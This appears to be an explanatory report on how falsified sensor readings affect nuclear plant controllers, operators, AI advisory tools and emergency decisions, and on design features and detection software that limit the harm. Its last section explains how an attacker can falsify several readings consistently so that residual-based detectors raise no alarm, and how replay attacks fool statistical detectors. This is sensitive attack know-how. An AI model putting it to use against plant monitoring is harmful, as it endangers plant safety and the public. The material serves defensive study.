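One security advantage of simulated training data is that nobody can poison them by tampering with the plant's sensors. KAERI is exploring ways to train its diagnosis module across several simulators so that it depends less on any one of them. It also plans to evaluate the finished system on a simulation testbed, but the results will be weak evidence of how the system copes with ageing sensors in a real plant.

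## What happens in an emergency when controllers and operators trust false readings?

An automatic controller acts on the reading from its sensor. If that reading is wrong, the controller moves the plant to the wrong state, and the display then indicates normal conditions. Operators have more information than a controller, but much of it comes from the same instruments, and in an emergency they have little time.

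### A controller that follows its sensor

Imagine a tank that drains through a pipe at the bottom, faster when it is fuller, while a valve controls how much water flows in. A controller has to hold the level at a setpoint, r. If the true level is L and the sensor reads b too high, the reading is

y = L + b

An integral controller keeps adjusting the valve for as long as the reading differs from the setpoint:

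change in valve opening per second = K × (r − y)

K is a constant that sets how strongly the controller responds. The valve comes to rest only when y = r, which means that

L = r − b

With a setpoint of 100 and a sensor that reads 10 too high, the level settles at 90 while the display shows 100. The result doesn't depend on K, so a faster controller would only reach the wrong level sooner. An AI controller trained to keep the reading at 100 would also bring the level to 90, unless it had other measurements to compare.

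Suppose the error appears suddenly, and the controller closes half the gap between the reading and the setpoint every minute.

| Minute | True level | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 |
| 1 | 95 | 105 |
| 2 | 92.5 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 91.25 | 101.25 |
| Eventually | 90 | 100 |

An operator would see the level jump to 110 and return smoothly to 100, as if the controller had dealt with a small disturbance. If the error instead grows by 1 unit a minute until it reaches 10, the display never rises above 102.

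A frozen reading can be worse. If the sensor sticks at 98, the controller keeps opening the valve because the reported shortfall never shrinks, and the tank may overflow. If the sensor sticks at exactly 100, the controller stops adjusting the valve, and the level drifts whenever the supply or the drain changes.

Nuclear plants use a loop of this kind to control the water level in a steam generator. According to Ayodeji and colleagues, the conventional version is a hardwired proportional-integral controller, which adds an immediate correction to the integral one. The integral part still stops changing only when the reading equals the setpoint, so a constant sensor error has the same final effect. Their review also cites a 2018 paper by Li and colleagues on how falsified readings could start an event at a reactor. The controller, with its program unchanged, would issue commands that push the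 reactor outside its intended range.

The consequences of a false reading depend on the size of the error and the plant's margins. A steam generator with slightly too little water still removes heat, but it has less water in reserve if the supply fails.

### Readings that hide danger and readings that invent it

A sensor that overstates the water level in a tank can hide a shortage, and one that understates it can indicate a shortage that doesn't exist. In a reactor, if false readings hide a danger, cooling or venting may start too late. If they indicate a danger that doesn't exist, they will probably lead to an unnecessary scram (emergency shutdown), which is expensive but safe for the core as long as the equipment that removes heat after shutdown works.

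El-Khatib and Madani describe a case in which an attacker slightly lowers the reported temperature or pressure inside the containment during an emergency. Operators see values within normal limits and delay emergency cooling or ventilation while the real values climb. In a more automated plant, an AI system trained on corrupted data might miss the problem, suppress alarms or recommend the wrong response, and a contained incident could grow into a series of failures.

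In this scenario, cooling would be delayed only if the protection system did nothing. In a typical pressurised water reactor, high containment pressure starts emergency cooling automatically. False displays alone would not prevent that, but they could lead operators to switch the cooling off, as happened at Three Mile Island. The scenario is more convincing for venting, which people usually have to order.

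The AI part of the scenario similarly assumes that the plant lets the AI system filter its conventional alarms. Otherwise, an AI system that fails to raise an alarm does not silence them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a hypothetical control room with far fewer staff and an AI warning system that ranks the alarms. There, a wrong "low priority" label would remove a safeguard that operators have today.

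El-Khatib and Madani give an example of invented danger in which falsely high turbine vibration readings force a scram. The protective equipment has to work, but it acts on a false value. A vibration feed that goes only to a maintenance engineer cannot stop a turbine, so the scenario assumes either that the turbine's automatic shutdown system receives and accepts the false values, or that operators stop the turbine by hand.

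They also describe an attacker who hides the wear in a coolant pump to gain time. If a main coolant pump then failed at full power, the low flow would normally trigger a scram, so this scenario too leads to core damage only if the protection system fails. Hidden wear is more worrying in a backup pump that runs only in tests and emergencies, because staff might not discover it until they needed the pump.

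El-Khatib and Madani argue that both kinds of false reading undermine operators' trust in their monitoring systems. Suppose that eight out of ten alarms on a panel are normally real. If someone adds 30 false alarms, only eight out of 40 are real, and operators who have learned that most alarms are false will respond more slowly to the real ones. False alarms can therefore help hide a real danger later, even if every later reading is accurate.

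### Procedures that branch on readings

In an emergency, operators follow written procedures that send them down one branch or another depending on what the instruments show. A much simplified procedure for falling coolant pressure might run as follows:

1. Check the radiation in the steam lines. If it is high in one of them, suspect a leak between the two water circuits and isolate that steam generator.
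2. If it is normal, check the containment pressure. If that is rising, suspect a broken pipe inside the building and confirm that emergency cooling is running.
3. If both are normal, look for a leak somewhere else.

Emergency procedures let operators act quickly without first working out what has gone wrong. But if the steam-line monitor falsely reads normal, a crew that follows every step correctly will miss the right branch of the procedure and leave the leaking steam generator connected. The procedures also have operators repeat basic checks, such as core cooling, so the crew may still discover the mistake.

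Some emergencies go beyond the procedures, for instance when several problems interact. Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, reanalysed simulator sessions in which five crews of active, licensed operators faced such situations. They examined whether the procedures had biased the crews' decisions and found evidence of bias. A deliberately falsified feed is likely to create this kind of situation, because the readings may not match any accident the procedure writers anticipated.

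### When the advice is wrong but the gauges are right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it. The second error is more relevant when readings hide a danger, but experiments have mostly measured the first.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with members of the public. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from an AI system, and could then change their answers. The study counted a switch to match wrong advice as automation bias, and the rate was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The study did not test whether people overlook what an AI system fails to mention.

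The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. In a nuclear plant, checking a doubtful reading can take a lot of extra work, such as sending someone to another building.

It is less clear whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, found that earlier research disagreed and suggested that the effect depends on the task. The evidence doesn't show that people under pressure always trust machines more, though an emergency would probably leave less time for checking.

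Many of these experiments may also exaggerate the problem for trained operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that matched their real work. Studies with similarly matched experts and tasks that did report bias had much weaker evidence for it. Several of the other studies asked paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

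Expertise does not fully protect people from bad advice, however. In a 2025 study by researchers at Ohio State University, nurses used AI predictions to judge which patients were in danger. AI Frontiers reports that the nurses did 53 to 67% better when the predictions were correct, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages describe changes in a score that could drop below zero, not the share of patients whom the nurses misjudged. Bad advice can therefore hurt performance more than good advice helps it. In Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, the researchers argue that developers should test people and AI together, because the AI's performance alone does not show how well people will perform with it.

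The NRC has run one such joint test on a reactor simulator. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues asked 31 people with no experience of nuclear plants to work through a 45-step emergency procedure for a complete loss of alternating-current power. At each step, software assessed the plant or suggested an action, and the participant approved or rejected the result. The software was wrong in six steps of every run, and participants knew that it was reliable but not perfect.

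Participants averaged 94% on the 17 steps that involved checking an instrument, but someone who approved every assessment would have scored 88%, because the software got 15 right. Participants therefore accepted at most about half of the wrong assessments. For changes in power output, they averaged 97%, compared with 90% for blind approval, so they accepted at most about a quarter of the wrong suggestions. The study's measure of dependence on the software uses the same formula as accuracy for these two tasks, so it cannot show how often participants followed bad advice.

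Participants did worse at monitoring gauges. When they had to watch one gauge for five minutes, their accuracy was 83%. They also had to acknowledge any of twelve other gauges that fell below 20%, and they caught only 58% of those drops. Yet they rated their workload at only about 17 out of 100. Watkins and colleagues suggest that automation may leave operators underoccupied and less alert. In a real emergency, operators could easily miss the gauge that contradicts a false reading.

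Licensed operators would probably do better than beginners, but they might trust a familiar system more. The experiment also tested only wrong advice. The instruments were correct, so a participant who looked carefully could always find the truth.

### When the displays are wrong

Few experiments have put licensed nuclear operators in front of false displays. The most direct is a pilot study reported in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019). A crew of two dealt with two kinds of coolant leak on a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory, one of them a relief valve stuck open, modelled on Three Mile Island. The crew faced each leak once with correct displays and twice with displays that falsely showed normal conditions. Other malfunctions were run in between so that the crew would not learn what to expect.

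The researchers expected the false displays to make the plant less safe, increase the operators' workload and lower their ratings of their own performance. None of these effects was statistically significant, and the core had enough cooling in every run. The operators explained that their job was to follow procedures and stabilise the plant, and that diagnosis came later. They did notice that some indicators didn't respond as they should, and joked after one scenario that it could be a cyber attack.

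The result is encouraging but doesn't show that operators can recognize false displays. In a presentation on the same study, Adams (2019) reports that the plant's automatic safety systems sometimes acted before the operators did. Those systems evidently still worked, and the outcome might have been different if the false values had reached them too.

The test was also very small. It used two operators, with 60 years of experience between them, while a normal crew has about five people. They saw the correct displays first, while they were still learning the simulator, which probably made those runs seem harder and hid any extra difficulty in later runs. Partway through, they also stopped trying to diagnose the faults and just followed the procedures. Adams proposed that later studies try to mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure, which would be a harder test of a crew that relies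 on procedures.

Operators may also be slow to suspect an attack. In a Norwegian simulator study presented in *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023), eight nuclear operators, working alone, each faced four faults that could have been technical failures or cyber attacks. Before the last two, they received a warning about a possible cyber incident. The warning did not significantly change their workload, confidence or understanding of the situation. Three of the eight raised the possibility of an attack, in four of the 16 runs after the warning. Nystad lists no such concern from the 16 runs before it.

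In interviews with four crews from the US and Sweden, Nystad found that operators would investigate abnormal readings but tended to assume a technical failure first. That is usually right, since faults are far more common than attacks. The crews had no procedures for cyber attacks, so they would use their existing ones to bring the plant to a safe state.

Air traffic controllers were also slow to suspect an attack in a related exercise. Five licensed controllers saw increasingly strange radar data, including clearly wrong altitudes for three aircraft. They suspected an attack only in the last scenario, when aircraft jumped back to earlier positions and the intruders put a message on the screen. The controllers then worked to let the aircraft land on their own. Reactor operators can shut down the reactor, but they still need accurate readings to keep it cool afterwards.

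### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Having a person review each AI recommendation before it takes effect is a good safeguard if the person and the AI make different mistakes. If the AI misjudges 10% of cases and the person independently misses 10% of its errors, a wrong action gets through in only 1% of cases.

Now suppose that both rely on the same feed, and that in a fraction f of cases it is false and convincing enough to mislead them both. If a is the AI's error rate on true readings and h is the share of those errors that the person misses, the chance of a wrong action is

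f + (1 − f) × a × h

With f at 2% and the other two rates at 10%, the result is about 3%, three times as high as before. Halving the person's error rate would reduce it only to about 2.5%, because the person's skill affects only the last term. An attacker can make this worse by timing the false readings to coincide with an accident, in which case a feed that is correct for the rest of the year is little help.

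Whether a person can catch the error therefore depends on where it arises and what else is available for comparison.

| What is wrong | What the person can check | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's conclusion, with true readings | The readings themselves | Good, given time |
| The feed to the AI only | The control room's own instruments | Good, if the person looks |
| The AI's feed and the digital displays | Hardwired gauges, or a colleague at the equipment | Uncertain |
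| The only sensor for a quantity | Related measurements, such as temperature instead of flow | Poor |

The first row describes the experiment by Watkins and colleagues. The second row is the most likely case for today's IIoT sensors, which mostly supplement a plant's existing instruments. The operators in the Idaho simulator were closer to the third row. They told the researchers that it would have helped to have someone play a colleague out in the plant who could report conditions there.

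Explanations from the AI do not solve the problem. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* that accurate explanations may make an operator more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. But an explanation can accurately describe how the model reasoned from false readings. If a tool reports that a pump is healthy because its vibration is low, an engineer who checks the same false reading will also see low vibration.

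Some decisions must also be made too quickly for a person to review them. Lackner and Zarka consider a human in the loop essential for actions that affect safety, but warn that this may not be enough for real-time decisions. In the NRC experiment, participants took about 17 seconds to complete an instrument check, which could include time waiting for the software's assessment. The controller at Purdue's research reactor uses readings that update every second, so a person could supervise it but not approve each movement.

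Lackner and Zarka recommend training staff to question AI outputs and recognise when they may be unreliable. Nystad's results suggest that a simple warning is not enough and operators need practice with realistic false readings. Even a well-trained operator needs a source of information that the attacker does not control. A plant that removes hardwired gauges or cuts the staff who can inspect equipment in person makes its human in the loop less useful, even if that person keeps the same formal authority.

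### Decisions outside the plant

Authorities near a damaged reactor have to decide whether people should stay indoors or leave. The main data they can use are readings from inside the plant, which show whether a release is likely, and readings from radiation monitors outside, which show whether one has happened.

Plant data are valuable in an emergency mainly because they can show damage to the core before monitors outside the plant detect radiation. Those monitors can reveal that plant data are false, but only after a release has begun. A release carried by a wind of 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres per hour, reaches a town 9 kilometres away in half an hour. If falsified plant data hide the core damage until a monitor at the site boundary detects radiation, the town has less than half an hour to respond, when correct data might have given it several hours.

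In the US, the Emergency Response Data System lets the regulator's experts follow an accident without taking up the operators' time. But even a well-protected link will transmit any false readings it receives. Calling the control room is not an independent check if the operators are looking at the same false values. The experts would have to ask where a reading came from and whether anyone had confirmed it with another instrument.

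Falsified radiation readings create the same two dangers as falsified plant instrument readings. People may stay outdoors, or remain in a place they should leave, because the readings don't show a release. Officials may also order a needless evacuation because the readings show a release that did not happen, and moving hospital patients and frail people can kill some of them, as it did around Fukushima Daiichi. If the readings show the radiation in the wrong place, officials could even send people towards it.

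Officials cannot always wait to find out which readings are true, as the false spikes at Chernobyl in 2022 showed. Waiting for confirmation can prevent a mistaken evacuation, but it could expose people to radiation if the readings are real.

More sensors could help, and Dudenhoeffer lists emergency management among the benefits of IIoT. One faulty monitor is easier to spot among 50 than among five. But extra sensors offer little protection against someone who controls the server that collects all their readings. Survey teams with handheld detectors don't rely on that server, though they can measure only one place at a time and may have to enter the area they are trying to assess.

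## Which features of plant design limit the harm?

A survey team's handheld detector is useful in an emergency because its readings bypass the server that an attacker may control. Designers apply the same idea inside the plant with extra measuring channels, backups of a different kind, physical limits and one-way links. These all work even if nobody has noticed that a reading is false.

### Four channels and a vote

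A protection system typically measures an important quantity, such as coolant pressure, through several channels, each with its own sensor and electronics. With two-out-of-four voting, the reactor scrams when any two of the four channels signal that the quantity has crossed its limit. One faulty channel therefore cannot cause or prevent a scram.

The system misses a real trip only if at least three channels fail to signal. If each channel has a failure chance p of 0.001 and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

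4 × p³ × (1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 0.000000004

or about 4 in a billion. Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables all four channels at once, such as a technician making the same calibration mistake on each. The chance of missing the trip becomes roughly

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or 5 in 100,000, which is more than 12,000 times as high.

Adding a fifth channel would hardly reduce the total risk. If any two of the five could trigger a scram, four would have to fail to block it, and the chance of four independent failures is about 5 in a trillion. But the common-cause risk would remain 5 in 100,000 however many channels were added. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would halve the total risk.

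Operating records show the same pattern. The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* draws on about 15,000 events at US reactors from 1984 to 1995. For one design, it estimates a 2.2 in 100,000 chance that the automatic system fails when needed, and attributes about 95% of that to common-cause failures. Nearly half of the total chance of failure came from the two circuit cards, one in each logic train, that pass on the order to release the control rods. These cards come after the sensors, so adding sensors would not have reduced that part of the risk. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while the reactor was shut down, and staff found the problem before restarting it.

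The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*, which covers another manufacturer's reactors up to 1998, puts the common-cause share above 99%. Across all manufacturers, 80% of the common-cause events came from normal wear or equipment outside its specification, and most of these weakened the equipment without disabling it. The figures are good evidence about accidental failures, but the listed causes don't include sabotage, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

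### Identical sensors on one network

Attackers deliberately look for a common cause that would make redundant sensors fail together. Under two-out-of-four voting, an attacker must falsify three channels to block a scram but only two to force one. If the four sensors share firmware, a gateway or a management password, one intrusion can reach them all. The chance that a needed scram is blocked is then at least the chance of that intrusion, however many sensors the plant has.

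Plants have mostly kept IIoT sensors out of protection systems, so for now this is mainly a warning to designers. It also applies to monitoring, where 50 wireless sensors of the same model may look like 50 independent checks but can share the same flaw. Ayodeji and colleagues warn that modern plants can inherit vendor-specific weaknesses. Buying from two vendors reduces this risk, unless their sensors use the same chip or software.

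Voting can also protect an AI model's inputs, within limits. If three sensors read 299, 300 and 301 and a fourth falsely reads 340, the average is 310 but the median is 300.5. If two of the four falsely read 340, the median can be as high as 320.5, and the model cannot determine from these numbers which pair is right.

The discovery of one bad sensor should also change how far staff trust the others. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, show how to calculate this for accidental failures. In the example above, the chance that a common cause has disabled all four channels is normally 5 in 100,000. Once staff find one channel dead and don't know why, it becomes

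(0.05 × 0.001) / 0.001 = 0.05

or 5 in 100, a thousand times as high. Testing the other three channels can rule out a shared fault and bring the estimate back down. If someone altered the first sensor deliberately, the 5% figure no longer applies, and staff should assume that the others are suspect until they have checked them.

### Backups of a different kind

Diversity means doing the same job in different ways, so that a single cause is less likely to make them all fail. Both water-level gauges at Fukushima Daiichi unit 1 relied on a reference column of water, and the same heat emptied both columns. A gauge based on another principle, such as how quickly a heated probe loses heat to its surroundings, might also have failed in those conditions, but it probably wouldn't have given the same wrong reading.

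The equipment that shuts down the reactor also needs diversity. In the Babcock & Wilcox study, the NRC assumed that operators would fail to scram the reactor by hand 1% of the time. Including this manual backup cut the chance of failure by about 99% for the Oconee design but by only 48% for Davis-Besse. At Oconee, one trip method drops the safety rods and another drops the regulating rods. At Davis-Besse, both methods drop all the rods, so a problem with the rods themselves can make both fail.

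In the Westinghouse design, a manual scram cut the risk by about 75%, mainly because its signal bypasses the two circuit cards. But operators have to know that a scram is necessary. If their displays show the same false readings that the automatic system relied on, an assumed failure rate of 1% would be far too low.

Hardwired and analogue backups protect against remote attacks because they have no software for an intruder to change, though someone with physical access can still rewire them. Common-cause failure is a bigger concern in digital systems than in analogue ones because digital systems tend to contain many similar components.

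US policy on these backups has become more flexible. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the NRC's commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations to justify their level of protection, even if that meant no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved this recommendation, with edits, in May 2023, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control*. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) covers common-cause failures from hidden design defects. A calculation that justifies omitting a backup based on the risk from such defects could still underestimate the risk from an attacker, because there are no comparable records for attacks.

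### Separate sensors for control and protection

The tank in the previous section shows why control and protection systems need separate sensors. If the controller's sensor reads 20 units too high, the controller lowers the true level from 100 to 80 while the display shows 100. A protection system with its own sensor and a lower limit of 85 would act when the true level fell to 85. If it shared the controller's sensor, it would receive a reading of 100 and do nothing, so the error that lowered the level would also block the response.

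When two systems share a sensor, electrical isolation between them does not protect against a false reading, because it passes on false values as accurately as true ones. If each system has its own sensor, an attacker has to compromise both sensors to falsify the readings of both systems. An AI model can receive a copy of a protection channel's reading through a one-way link, but its output should have no route back into that channel.

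### Cooling that needs no readings

Passive cooling relies on natural processes such as gravity and convection instead of powered pumps. *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactors* (Maccarone, Brulles and colleagues, 2025) describes a demanding test of whether such features are enough. Analysts assume the attacker controls every digital device in the plant and can order anything the equipment is physically able to do. If the design still prevents an unacceptable outcome, they do not need to estimate the attacker's skill, and the result will hold even if hacking tools improve.

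In some sodium-cooled reactors, air rises past the outside of the reactor vessel and carries heat away. Maccarone and colleagues list sensors for this system but no actuators. A false reading might alarm an operator, but the system has no motor or valve for it to shut off.

Other systems are only partly passive. The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi unit 1 could run without pumps but needed its valves open, and managers wrongly believed it was running. A designer who claims that cooling is passive should therefore be able to list every part that must move before cooling starts.

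The NRC's June draft guide, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), puts defences in a similar order. Owners first look for design features that rule out a serious outcome, then block access to whatever remains vulnerable, and rely on active detection and response last. However, they need not analyse a cyber attack in which someone also physically tampers with analogue, fail-safe or independent protective equipment. The analysis can therefore omit an insider who disables a backup by hand while false readings hide the damage, although the plant's physical security programme should make such tampering harder.

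### Limits on what a controller can command

A physical interlock or stop prevents equipment from making a dangerous movement, whatever command it receives. In the tank example, a level reading stuck at 98 makes the controller keep opening the inlet valve, and the tank may overflow. Suppose the tank is 130 units high and a mechanical stop limits the inflow to the rate at which the tank drains at a level of 120. The water cannot stay above 120 for long, because it would drain faster than it came in. This holds for any false reading and any controller, including an AI.

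The auxiliary rod in Purdue's PUR-1 reactor limits harm in a similar way, because no command to the rod can change the reactor's power more than slightly.

Some interlocks, however, depend on sensors. An interlock that keeps a valve closed while pressure is high will allow it to open if the pressure reading is falsely low. The stop in the tank example prevents overflow, but it doesn't keep a controller from emptying the tank. A stop that is safe in normal operation might also prevent operators from adding enough water in an emergency, so designers may have to provide an override, which then needs its own protection.

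### Zones and one-way links

A security zone is a group of systems with a common boundary and the same level of protection. Maccarone and colleagues offer a template with four levels. They number the levels in the opposite order to the Purdue model, so level 4 has the strongest protection.

| Security level | What it contains | Links to other levels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety systems | Sends data to levels 3 and 2 through a data diode |
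| 3 | Control systems and control room displays | Sends data to level 2 and receives only acknowledgements |
| 2 | Work control, approved documents, engineering historian | Exchanges data with level 1 through a firewall |
| 1 | Office, business and engineering computers | Reaches the internet through a firewall; wireless allowed |

A firewall filters messages using rules that an intruder who takes control of it may be able to change. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, points out that nobody can reprogram a data diode to pass data both ways, because its direction is enforced in hardware. An intruder in the office network cannot send a command to a safety system, change a sensor's settings or install malware through the diode. The link between levels 3 and 2 is weaker because acknowledgements travel back through it.

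False data can still travel outward through the diode. For example, a vibration sensor on a backup pump with a worn bearing might read too low. The reading passes through the diode to a maintenance AI, which reports that the pump is healthy, so an engineer postpones the repair. The diode has worked as designed, but the AI's wrong advice has returned to the plant through the engineer, and the pump may fail when the plant needs it.

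One-way links also block useful traffic. The receiving computer cannot request a missing reading, and a supplier cannot send a security update inwards. Staff may have to carry updates in on a memory stick or laptop, which creates another way in. Maccarone and colleagues' template requires staff to scan such devices before bringing them into levels 3 and 4.

The template's designers list five attack pathways: portable devices, physical access, wired networks, wireless networks and the supply chain. A data diode closes only the wired path, and only at the boundary where it is installed. The template leaves out the supply chain because securing it means imposing requirements on outside companies.

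Wireless sensors make network boundaries harder to define. The NRC draft recommends that the network boundary around the most critical systems match the physical one, but a radio signal can pass through a wall. A remotely operated microreactor has a more basic problem, because its operators have to send commands across that boundary. For any network design that supports remote operation or AI, the draft calls for an analysis of how an attacker could gain access and an analysis of the individual systems, to confirm that the protection is sufficient.

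For existing plants, Dudenhoeffer describes a less strict alternative to a diode, a "brokered" historian. An intermediary service collects the plant's data and passes it to the database, so outside users never connect directly to the equipment. This is more flexible, but the broker is software, and an intruder who controlled it could alter every reading it handled.

### Checking devices and the people who supply them

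Device authentication can stop an intruder from passing off a laptop as a pressure gauge but, like a signature, cannot show that a genuine gauge is reading correctly. Sandia found three zero-trust principles essentially impossible to apply to current control systems, all concerning access: granting it one session at a time, adjusting the rules to circumstances, and checking identity again before allowing it. Dudenhoeffer adds that such complexity conflicts with safety guidance to keep control systems as simple as possible. It is easier to start applying these principles in a new monitoring network, because a short delay in a vibration reading does little harm.

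Calibration checks can catch errors that authentication misses, because they compare the sensor with a separate reference instrument. If staff calibrate four channels on the same day each year, a fault that affects all four can last up to 12 months. Checking one channel every three months could reveal the fault within three months, with no extra work. Staggering the checks also makes it less likely that one badly adjusted reference instrument will miscalibrate every channel.

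Routine tours of the plant also have a good record of finding faults. In the Babcock & Wilcox study, staff found component failures mainly through testing or routine tours, and none through a real demand for a scram. But most of those faults were accidental wear, which nobody was trying to hide. The staff who concealed a containment leak at Fukushima Daiichi in the early 1990s knew a test was coming and prepared for it. Unannounced rounds and tamper-evident seals make such concealment harder. IIoT sensors are attractive partly because staff can visit machines less often, but a plant that cancels its rounds to save money also loses a check on those sensors.

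Some problems are easier to stop before equipment enters the plant. Lackner and Zarka recommend inspecting most electronic items that enter a facility, including kinds that nobody used to consider a security concern. They warn about falsified suppliers, tampering in transit and grey-market parts of uncertain origin. If a plant does not want a component's networking function, staff may have to remove the networking hardware, which is more reliable than disabling it in the settings because an update could switch it back on.

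Even carefully chosen sensors can become a weak point later. Lackner and Zarka cite an average construction time of 92 months for reactors built between 1976 and 2009. By the time a new plant opens, the sensor manufacturer may have stopped supporting them or gone out of business.

### Reliability and resilience before prevention

In January 2026, Lackner and Zarka recommended that highly digital nuclear facilities put reliability and resilience before the "unrealistic goal of preventing every attack". Reliability here means removing opportunities for digital systems to affect fundamental safety functions, for example by using passive safety systems, and managing the remaining risk through cyber security. Resilience means returning to safe, stable operation quickly after an incident.

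The case for reliability is strong when the danger is to the core, because engineers can check whether the core stays cool when every sensor reading is wrong, even though nobody can list every way to falsify thousands of readings. The recommendation also allows for prevention, since Lackner and Zarka still consider layered defences and detection essential.

Reliability does less to limit other kinds of harm. Passive cooling cannot stop a false radiation reading from causing a needless evacuation, or a false vibration reading from shutting down a turbine. Limiting those harms depends more on independent measurements and quick recovery. A slow recovery can be expensive even where no reactor is involved. Dudenhoeffer reports that a cyber attack in September 2025 stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month and added £196 million in cyber-related costs.

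The larger difficulty is that many of the best features have to be part of the original design. Maccarone and colleagues write that most US plants began operating with no thought given to cyber security, and that owners later "wrapped" protection around them. This often leaves one large zone that depends heavily on guards, locks and control of portable devices.

| Feature | Adding it to an existing plant | Main obstacle |
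|---|---|---|
| Passive cooling | Very hard | Depends on the layout of the reactor and buildings |
| Diverse sensors and backups | Hard | Space, cables and safety approval |
| Smaller security zones | Hard | Existing systems already rely on one another |
| Authentication on control networks | Very hard | Delay, old equipment and new ways to fail |
| Data diode for monitoring | Moderate | Needs a suitable point from which to copy data |
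| Staggered calibration, seals and inspections | Easier | Staff time |

Seemingly small obstacles can stop a project. Dudenhoeffer lists full equipment cabinets, too little cooling for extra computers, no route for a cable, no power supply, and floors or supports that cannot carry more weight. Old software adds to the problem. He expects a review of a typical plant to find Windows 7, Windows XP and even older systems, which no longer receive regular security updates.

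New plants built to old designs, such as the APR1400, can have some of the same problems. Their owners can still specify separate sensors, one-way links and removable networking hardware before the equipment arrives, but it is probably too late to change how the core stays cool.

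## How well can software detect falsified readings?

Detection software is easier to add to an existing plant than passive cooling or a second set of sensors, because it can run on a copy of the readings the plant already collects. In published tests it has caught many falsified readings, usually because they conflicted with readings the researchers had not altered. It has done worse when the false readings were consistent with each other, and it has not yet been shown to reliably tell an attack from a faulty sensor.

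### From prediction to alarm

Most of this software is passive, meaning that it watches the readings without disturbing the plant. It usually compares readings with predictions, as a digital twin does, in three steps:

1. A model predicts what a sensor should read, using other sensors, earlier readings or both.
2. The software subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual.
3. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the software raises an alarm.

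Suppose a model has learned how a motor's temperature depends on its electric current. At the present current it predicts 68°C, but the sensor reads 60°C, so the residual is −8°C. If the software's threshold is 5°C in either direction, it raises an alarm. The alarm shows only that the two readings don't fit the model. Either reading may be false, or staff may have fitted a better cooling fan after the training data was collected.

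Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but can also reduce accuracy when readings are falsified. Vasili and colleagues tested several thresholds on data from PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor. The lowest wrongly flagged 35% of normal operation, and one three times as high flagged 3%. Raising the threshold to five times the lowest reduced this only to 2%, while accuracy during a replay of one signal fell from 96% to 86%.

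### Readings that leave no residual

Imagine a reactor whose coolant warms by 0.3°C for every 1% of power. A detector reads the power p and the warming w, and calculates

residual = w − 0.3 × p

The software raises an alarm if the residual is more than 2°C in either direction. The reactor is at full power, and both sensors have a little noise.

| Readings | Power | Warming | Residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
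| Both true | 101% | 29.8°C | −0.5°C | No |
| Power falsified | 81% | 29.8°C | +5.5°C | Yes |
| Both falsified to match | 81% | 23.8°C | −0.5°C | No |

In the last row, the power reading is wrong by 20 percentage points, but the residual, including its noise, is exactly the same as before the attack. A 50-point error would also leave the residual unchanged if the attacker changed the warming reading by 15°C to match.

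Liu, Ning and Reiter set out the general form in 2011, in work on electricity grids. Let x be the true state of the system and H a table of numbers that converts this state into the readings z:

z = Hx + noise

The detector uses the readings to estimate the state as x̂, and the residual is z − Hx̂. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any c, the estimate shifts to x̂ + c and the residual becomes

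(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The c cancels out. In the example, H is the pair (1, 0.3) and c is −20.

This proof covers linear models, and neural networks are not linear. But any detector that compares readings with predictions has a similar weakness, because it will not flag falsified readings that match the predictions.

To exploit the blind spot fully, an attacker has to know how the readings relate and control all of them. One true reading from a third sensor, such as a separate neutron detector, could expose the deception. A replay, as at Natanz, doesn't require that knowledge. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that, over a long replay, the output of a standard statistical detector on a linear system becomes almost the same as it would be with no attack.

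### Four kinds of detector

Statistical change detection compares a sensor's recent readings with its own past. One common method, the cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they become significant:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + reading − usual value − allowance)

If a motor usually runs at 60°C and the allowance is 1°C, a reading of 62°C adds 1 to the sum. With an alarm limit of 5, one such reading doesn't set off the alarm, but six in a row do because they bring the sum to 6. The method needs little computing power and suits sudden changes, but it can miss replayed readings from normal operation.

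Forecasting networks learn how readings normally change over time. They are often recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. Common designs include the long short-term memory (LSTM) network and the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU). These networks can follow a reactor through a start-up or shutdown, when its usual average is not a useful guide. However, they use recent readings as inputs, so a slow falsification can shift the forecast toward the false values, as it can with a self-correcting digital twin.

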